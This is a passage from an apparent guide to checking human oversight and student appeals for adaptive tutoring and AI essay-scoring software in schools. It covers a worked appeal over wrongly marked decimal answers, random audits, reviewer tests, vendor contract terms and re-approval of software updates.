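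In a school, one wrong estimate may have reached the learner model, the group list, the end-of-term report, next year's teacher and a dashboard alert. The reviewer should have a list of these places and tick each one off. Where a wrong mark counted towards a grade, the old mark should stay visible beside the new one, as it would after an override. The Texas Education Agency provides a good model. For the first tests it rescored automatically, it sent districts a report with the original and updated essay scores.

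The same error may have affected other students. In summer 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, read her students' state-test essays alongside their preliminary scores, and some of the scores made no sense. The state's contractor had used AI to mark the essays. After the teacher complained and the state learned of the problem, the contractor checked for errors beyond Lowell. This wider check led to corrections for about 1,400 wrongly scored essays, by the state's count.

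### Rosa's placement

Suppose the school plans to put Rosa in the lower maths group next year. The tutoring program estimated her skill at 0.41 and suggested that group, and the head of department agreed. Her mother appeals.

| School day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The school tells the family about the planned placement. The notice says that the program suggested it because it had marked 11 of Rosa's last 30 fraction answers wrong, and that the head of department made the decision. |
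| 3 | Her mother emails: "She can do fractions. She writes them as decimals." |
| 4 | The school confirms that it has received the appeal and that Rosa stays on the higher group's list for now. It names the reviewer, a maths teacher who has never taught her. |
| 8 | Rosa answers 20 new questions on paper, without a time limit and with a teaching assistant in the room. |
| 9 | The reviewer marks the paper, reads two pieces of classwork and writes down a decision, then opens the program's log. |
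| 11 | The family gets the decision and the reasons. |
| 15 | The school finishes correcting its records and reports the fault to the provider. |

The paper has 20 questions because the short check from the earlier sections isn't reliable enough for a decision that lasts a year. Suppose the higher group suits students who get about 80% of such questions right, and that 60% is too low. The short check would pass 76% of students at the 80% level and 37% of those at the 60% level. A 20-question paper with a pass mark of 14 would pass 91% and 25%. Because one in four of the weaker students would still pass, the reviewer reads the classwork too. The school should set the pass mark before anyone sits the paper.

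Rosa gets 17 out of 20, and the classwork is sound, so the reviewer writes "higher group". The log then shows that 9 of her 11 "wrong" answers were decimals equal to the expected fractions. She had really got 28 out of 30 right. The reasons fit into a short letter:

> Rosa will be in the higher maths group. She answered 17 of 20 questions correctly on paper, and her classwork shows that she can add fractions with different denominators. The tutoring program had marked nine correct answers wrong because she wrote them as decimals. We have corrected her record and told the company that makes the program.

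If Rosa had got 11 out of 20, the reviewer would have kept her in the lower group, and the letter would have explained which kinds of question she missed and when the school would look at her placement again. The log would still have shown nine correct answers marked wrong. The school should correct those marks even though the appeal failed, or the program will keep using them to choose her exercises.

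The reviewer spends about 70 minutes on each appeal, with 10 minutes for marking, 20 for the classwork, 20 for the log and 20 for the letter. If 8 families in a year group of 150 appeal, the reviews take a little over nine hours in total.

The school then searches the log for other students whose decimals the program rejected. Say it finds six, two of whom are just below the cut-off for the higher group. Both get the same 20 questions and the same reviewer, although their parents did not appeal.

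## Checking that challenges and oversight work

Rosa's school found the other students whose decimal answers had been rejected only because her mother sent an email. Without that email, an inspector would have found nothing wrong in the school's records, which would have shown a program running normally, a teacher with the power to override it, and no complaints.

This problem extends beyond tutoring. The EDDS Institute, which audits school software, examined ten widely used platforms in the UK between September and December 2025. It told Parliament's Education Committee that companies could typically show policies and documents, but not working controls that anyone could verify.

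Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of judging oversight under the EU AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. This needs few resources, but a school could tick the first item after showing its staff one slide. The auditor can also test the overseers by having them supervise the system for a while and counting how many of its errors they notice and correct. Langer and colleagues warn that these tests need time and expertise, and that the results may not carry over to other settings. They suggest testing where the checklist leaves doubt. Their paper argues its case without data on either method. A school can run a small version of the test in a few hours.

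### What the figures can mean

A school that keeps the records described earlier can calculate six measures almost for free. None of them is easy to interpret alone.

| Measure | A low figure can mean | A high figure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the software's choices that teachers override | The software is usually right, or nobody is looking | The software is poor, or teachers overrule it too readily |
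| Challenges per student | There are few errors, or students don't know they can object | There are many errors, students trust the process, or some are trying to skip work |
| Share of challenges upheld | Most challenges are weak, or reviewers defer to the first decision | The system is faulty, or only the strongest cases get as far as a review |
| Time to remedy | The school is efficient, or the reviewer barely reads the work | Reviews are careful, or nobody is dealing with them |
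| Use by students who are disabled, poor or learning the language | They meet fewer errors, or something stops them objecting | They meet more errors, or staff help them to object |
| Later results of students whose challenge succeeded | The check is too easy, or they missed teaching while they waited | The challenges were right, or mainly strong students challenge |

The override rate doesn't show what share of the software's mistakes staff catch. Suppose two schools each use software to place 150 students in maths groups, and each head of department changes three placements. At one school, those were the only three placements the software got wrong, but at the other they were three of 15. Both schools report an override rate of 2%. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore lists the error detection rate as a measure alongside the frequency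 of overrides. The detection rate is much more useful, but calculating it requires someone to find out which decisions were wrong. The checklist also treats a constant need for human correction as a sign that a system isn't ready for use, so a high override rate isn't a good result.

Schools also need something to compare the number of challenges with. If 600 students each finish 40 topics a year, the software makes 24,000 decisions about when to move a student on. Suppose it gets 2% of those decisions wrong, and half the errors hold a student back too long. That gives 240 cases in which a student had good reason to object. If the school received 12 challenges all year, students challenged at most one in twenty of those cases.

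The Texas rescoring figures showed that the share of appeals upheld isn't an error rate, but a high share is still a warning. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, draft guidance from the UK regulator, says that if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may have a problem. A share near zero is harder to interpret, so a school can give a few refused appeals to a second reviewer who doesn't know the outcome and count how often the two reviewers agree.

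Time to remedy should be measured until the school has corrected the last record, since a family can get a friendly letter weeks before the learner model changes. The slowest case matters as much as the typical one. The ICO's draft allows one month for a challenge to a significant automated decision, plus two more if the case is complex. That would be far too slow for a student who can't get past a practice topic.

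Comparing appeal rates between groups of students is important, but difficult when there are few appeals. Suppose 45 of the 150 students in a year group come from low-income families, and one of the year's eight appeals came from them. A proportional share would be two or three, but even if income made no difference, a result this low would turn up about one year in four. The school should add several years together, or count challenges made in the software, which are more common.

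Comparing each group's challenges with the errors it meets is better than aiming for equal use. For example, if the program wrongly rejects the way one group of students learned to write decimals at a previous school, that group ought to challenge more. Gaube and colleagues assign this comparison to the people who monitor a system over time. The school can match the counts to its own records on language, disability and income, so the provider doesn't need to know which students are disabled.

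The fairest simple way to judge later results is to compare students whose challenge succeeded with students who reached the same topic by the software's ordinary rule. If both groups do about equally well there, the check is working. The school should also follow the students whose challenge failed. If most of them then finish the topic very quickly, the check is too strict.

### A random audit

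A random audit can find errors that nobody has complained about. An auditor picks 150 recent decisions at random, no more than one per student, and checks each against fresh evidence. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, the chance that all 150 are right is 0.98^150, or just under 5%, so the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong decision.

If the audit finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 2%, which could still mean nearly 480 errors among the 24,000 decisions. If it finds three, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 5.7%. That is precise enough to tell a sound system from a bad one, but not to rank two decent ones.

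The EDPS checklist suggests reviewing a set share of the log, for example 10%. For tutoring, a set number works better, because the value of the review depends on how many cases the auditor sees. Ten per cent of 24,000 decisions is 2,400, too many for a school to check, while 10% of one class's 28 placements is about three. The school should check all 28.

The fresh evidence can be the same short check that students get when they challenge the software, but that check is sometimes wrong too. Of 150 students who all know their topic, about 11 would fail it because of slips. A school that counted every failure as a software error would report a 7% error rate even if the software had made no errors. A teacher therefore has to look at the written work of every student whose result disagrees with the software, and only the cases where the software still looks wrong count as errors.

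The sample should include students the software moved on as well as those it held back. If the school wants a separate figure for each group, it needs 150 students from each, because a sample of 75 has only a 78% chance of including an error if the error rate is 2%. Any student the audit finds in the wrong place should get the remedy immediately.

The retention questions in ALEKS already work a little like this. A buyer could ask any provider whether it uses similar questions and what share of students still get them right.

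### Known errors among ordinary cases

An audit measures the software together with any corrections teachers have already made. To measure a reviewer, the school needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It could mix 20 wrong decisions with 40 right ones and ask the reviewer to judge all 60. At two minutes each, this takes two hours, which can be spread over a term.

Suppose she catches 12 of the 20, or 60%. With so few cases, her true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If she takes a course and then catches 15, the new range is 53% to 89%, which overlaps the old one so much that the course may have done nothing. If she caught 60 of 100 known errors, the range would be narrower, 50% to 69%. One school will rarely have that many known errors, but several schools using the same program could pool theirs to measure their reviewers as a group.

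Even a small test can show when review is only a formality. A reviewer who catches five of 20 errors in the test almost certainly misses more than half of such errors.

Her verdicts on the 40 correct cases matter too, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 errors. If she overturns eight of the 40, she rejects correct advice about as often as the tutors studied by Chen and colleagues.

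The test probably overstates how well she catches errors, because she knows it is a test and one case in three is wrong, whereas in ordinary work it might be one in fifty. The test also can't show how often errors occur, so a school needs the random audit to measure that. *From Source-Based Quizzes to Reteaching Decisions* (2026), a guide to a classroom quiz tool called ClassQuest, notes the same limit in its own software tests, which used constructed cases.

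Hiding the known errors in the reviewer's real queue would make the test more realistic, but it is harder to do ethically, because no planted error may reach a student. The EDPS accepts planted anomalies only where the test neither affects individuals nor harms the overseers' performance. A reviewer can be expected to miss some planted errors, and a wrong placement could then reach a student. Even a false alert withdrawn an hour later could do harm, because it may already have lowered the teacher's opinion of the student's work.

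The test cases should therefore be old ones with the names removed, or invented ones, in a copy of the system that can't write to any student's record. Classroom teachers can't be tested secretly this way because they would notice a student who isn't in their class, so random audits work better for them. The method does suit people who review strangers' work, such as appeal reviewers, placement panels and remote tutors.

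Staff should know that tests happen, even if they don't know when, so that the school isn't tricking them. The results should stay out of appraisal for the same reason that override records should. Each reviewer should see which errors she missed so that she can learn from them.

### What outside audits and standards cover

A buyer might hope that somebody else has done this work. Several organisations have recently audited educational software, but they checked other things.

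| Who looked | At what | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | 28 providers used in UK schools | Data protection |
| EDDS Institute | Ten platforms used in UK schools | Governance, security, safeguarding, children's rights |
| *We'll Fix It Later* | 48 platforms, mostly in the US and India | What their public privacy documents disclose |
| EdReports | Ten US curriculum and software companies | Their AI features, and the claims and evidence for them |

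ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) reports on audits from 2024 and 2025. Leiu writes in a law firm's summary, *ICO spotlight on Edtech*, that several providers used children's data to train AI features or adaptive learning components, and that many couldn't show a proper legal basis for this reuse. The coders for *We'll Fix It Later* (2026) scored only documents within a click or two of each platform's home page, so a low score may just mean a document was hard to find. The EDDS Institute kept its ten vendors anonymous, so schools can't use the results to choose a product.

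EdReports, an American non-profit that reviews teaching materials, found that one of the ten companies it examined offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning (Apfel, *Study*, EdSurge, September 2026). The result was similar in a pilot in England, where a government-funded evidence board found most companies' claims about their products "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, 2026).

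None of these exercises checked whether a sample of an adaptive system's decisions were right for the students. No one seems to have published an independent audit of that kind for any adaptive tutoring product.

Product standards don't fill the gap yet. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out what England expects of generative AI products in schools. Its January 2026 version asks suppliers to log prompts and responses, test new versions before release, report when a new feature changes the product's purpose, and support their claims with evidence. These requirements are useful for a chatbot tutor, but they don't cover a maths program that uses knowledge tracing and no generative AI. The required complaints procedure is for safety problems, so it isn't clear that it would help a student who is stuck on fractions.

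In November the government proposed that educational technology, including AI tutoring tools, would have to meet safety standards, including on emotional and developmental harm, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). Inspectors will still have to run the audit to find out whether the mastery estimates are accurate.

### What the contract has to secure

Schools need the provider's data to check whether challenges and oversight work, and they should ask for it before they sign a contract. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for educational AI, says institutions should be able to inspect a system through independent parties, not only through screens the vendor controls. In the ICO's audits, about 70% of providers had contracts with schools that lacked detail or left out legally required terms.

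| Term | What the provider agrees to | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The school can download every answer, how the program marked it, the expected answer, hints and times, until the deadline for appeals has passed | Nobody can find the nine rejected decimals |
| Reasons | For each topic, which answers and which threshold led to the decision | The school can only tell a family that the computer decided |
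| Version history | A dated list of changes to the model, thresholds, marking rules and skill labels, and the version behind each decision | A reviewer in May can't reconstruct a decision from October |
| Export of the learner model | Estimates and the answers behind them, in an ordinary file format, at any time and when the contract ends | The students start again from nothing with a new provider |
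| Notice of updates | Thirty days' warning of any change that affects decisions, with new features off until the school turns them on | A feedback tool starts proposing grades and nobody notices |
| Testing | Test accounts, and permission to run audits and share the results with other schools | Each school finds the same fault separately |

The export has to include the student's answers because an estimate means little outside the model that produced it, and a new provider that imported only an estimate of 0.80 could badly misjudge the student. The contract should also say what happens to the old provider's copy. According to Schools Week, the ICO wants contracts to state whether the provider will delete or return personal data when the contract ends.

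For a chatbot tutor, version history has to cover the instructions as well as the model. *ELEVATE* (2026), a design for chatbot tutors, proposes letting teachers and school leaders see which prompts, refusal rules and source materials were active for a given class or assignment. Without that information, someone reading a transcript can see what the tutor told Rosa but can't tell why it said it.

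These terms mostly don't expose trade secrets, though providers may object that they do. A list of Rosa's answers and the threshold she missed reveals very little about the code. A more serious difficulty is that a single school often has to accept the company's standard terms. Districts and groups of schools can bargain, and a small school can at least test the claim during the sale by opening a trial account, answering ten questions, some of them wrong on purpose, and asking the salesperson to show everything behind the resulting estimate. A company that can't do this during the sale is unlikely to do it during an appeal.

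### When an update needs fresh approval

All of this evidence is about a particular version of the software. If the provider swaps the model, changes the threshold or rewrites the marking rules, the audit no longer describes the software in use. The reviewers' experience also becomes outdated, because they have learned to spot the old version's mistakes. The EDPS says oversight arrangements should be re-evaluated whenever the system is updated, since a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete.

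Schools may not know when a tool has been updated. A Pennsylvania principal told EdSurge that some tools his school was already using had AI in them that nobody had mentioned. Another interviewee, Lora Kaiser of the Center for Education Market Dynamics, wants schools to be able to choose whether to accept each AI update.

Biranchi Poudyal, a doctoral researcher writing in Internet Policy Review, argues that universities should renew their approval of an AI tool when it moves from feedback to grading, when its role in misconduct cases changes, or when a human enters the process later than before. Poudyal would leave the decision to the academics responsible for assessment, using evidence from technical and purchasing staff. The idea comes partly from the AI Act, whose Article 43(4) requires a new formal assessment when a high-risk system that has already passed one is substantially modified.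 Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider planned and documented them in advance.

Requiring new approval for every update would be unworkable and sometimes harmful. A correction that makes the program accept 0.5 for 1/2 should go live the same day without approval, and changes to colours or spelling don't need approval either. Changes that affect decisions about students, such as a new model, threshold or list of skills, need a test first. Changes to the software's purpose, or to which decisions people still make, should go back to whoever originally approved the software.

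A second random audit is a poor test of an update. To have a four in five chance of noticing that the error rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, a school would have to audit about 1,100 decisions before the update and 1,100 after it. Replaying old data takes much less work. The provider runs last term's answers through both versions and lists every student whose status changes. If the new version would have held back 40 students whom the old one moved on, a teacher can look at some of their work and judge which version was right. The old version chose the exercises in the log, so a replay can't show how students would have responded to different ones, but it will reveal a change in marking or in the threshold before the update reaches students.

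Many products run online in a single version for all customers, so a school may not be able to refuse an update. It can still stop using the scores for grades and placements until someone has run the test, and let students keep practising in the meantime.

An unchanged program can also go wrong, because students change how they use it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined ALEKS data and found that the odds of a right answer on randomly assigned retention questions had fallen by 25%. For a student with a 60% chance of a right answer, the chance would drop to about 53%. The paper attributes the fall to students getting answers from generative AI, which the software then counts as knowledge. The cause is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't observe AI use and the retention questions came from placement tests. A school should still repeat its random audit every year, even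 if the version history lists no changes, and students should do it in a room with a teacher and no other screens.
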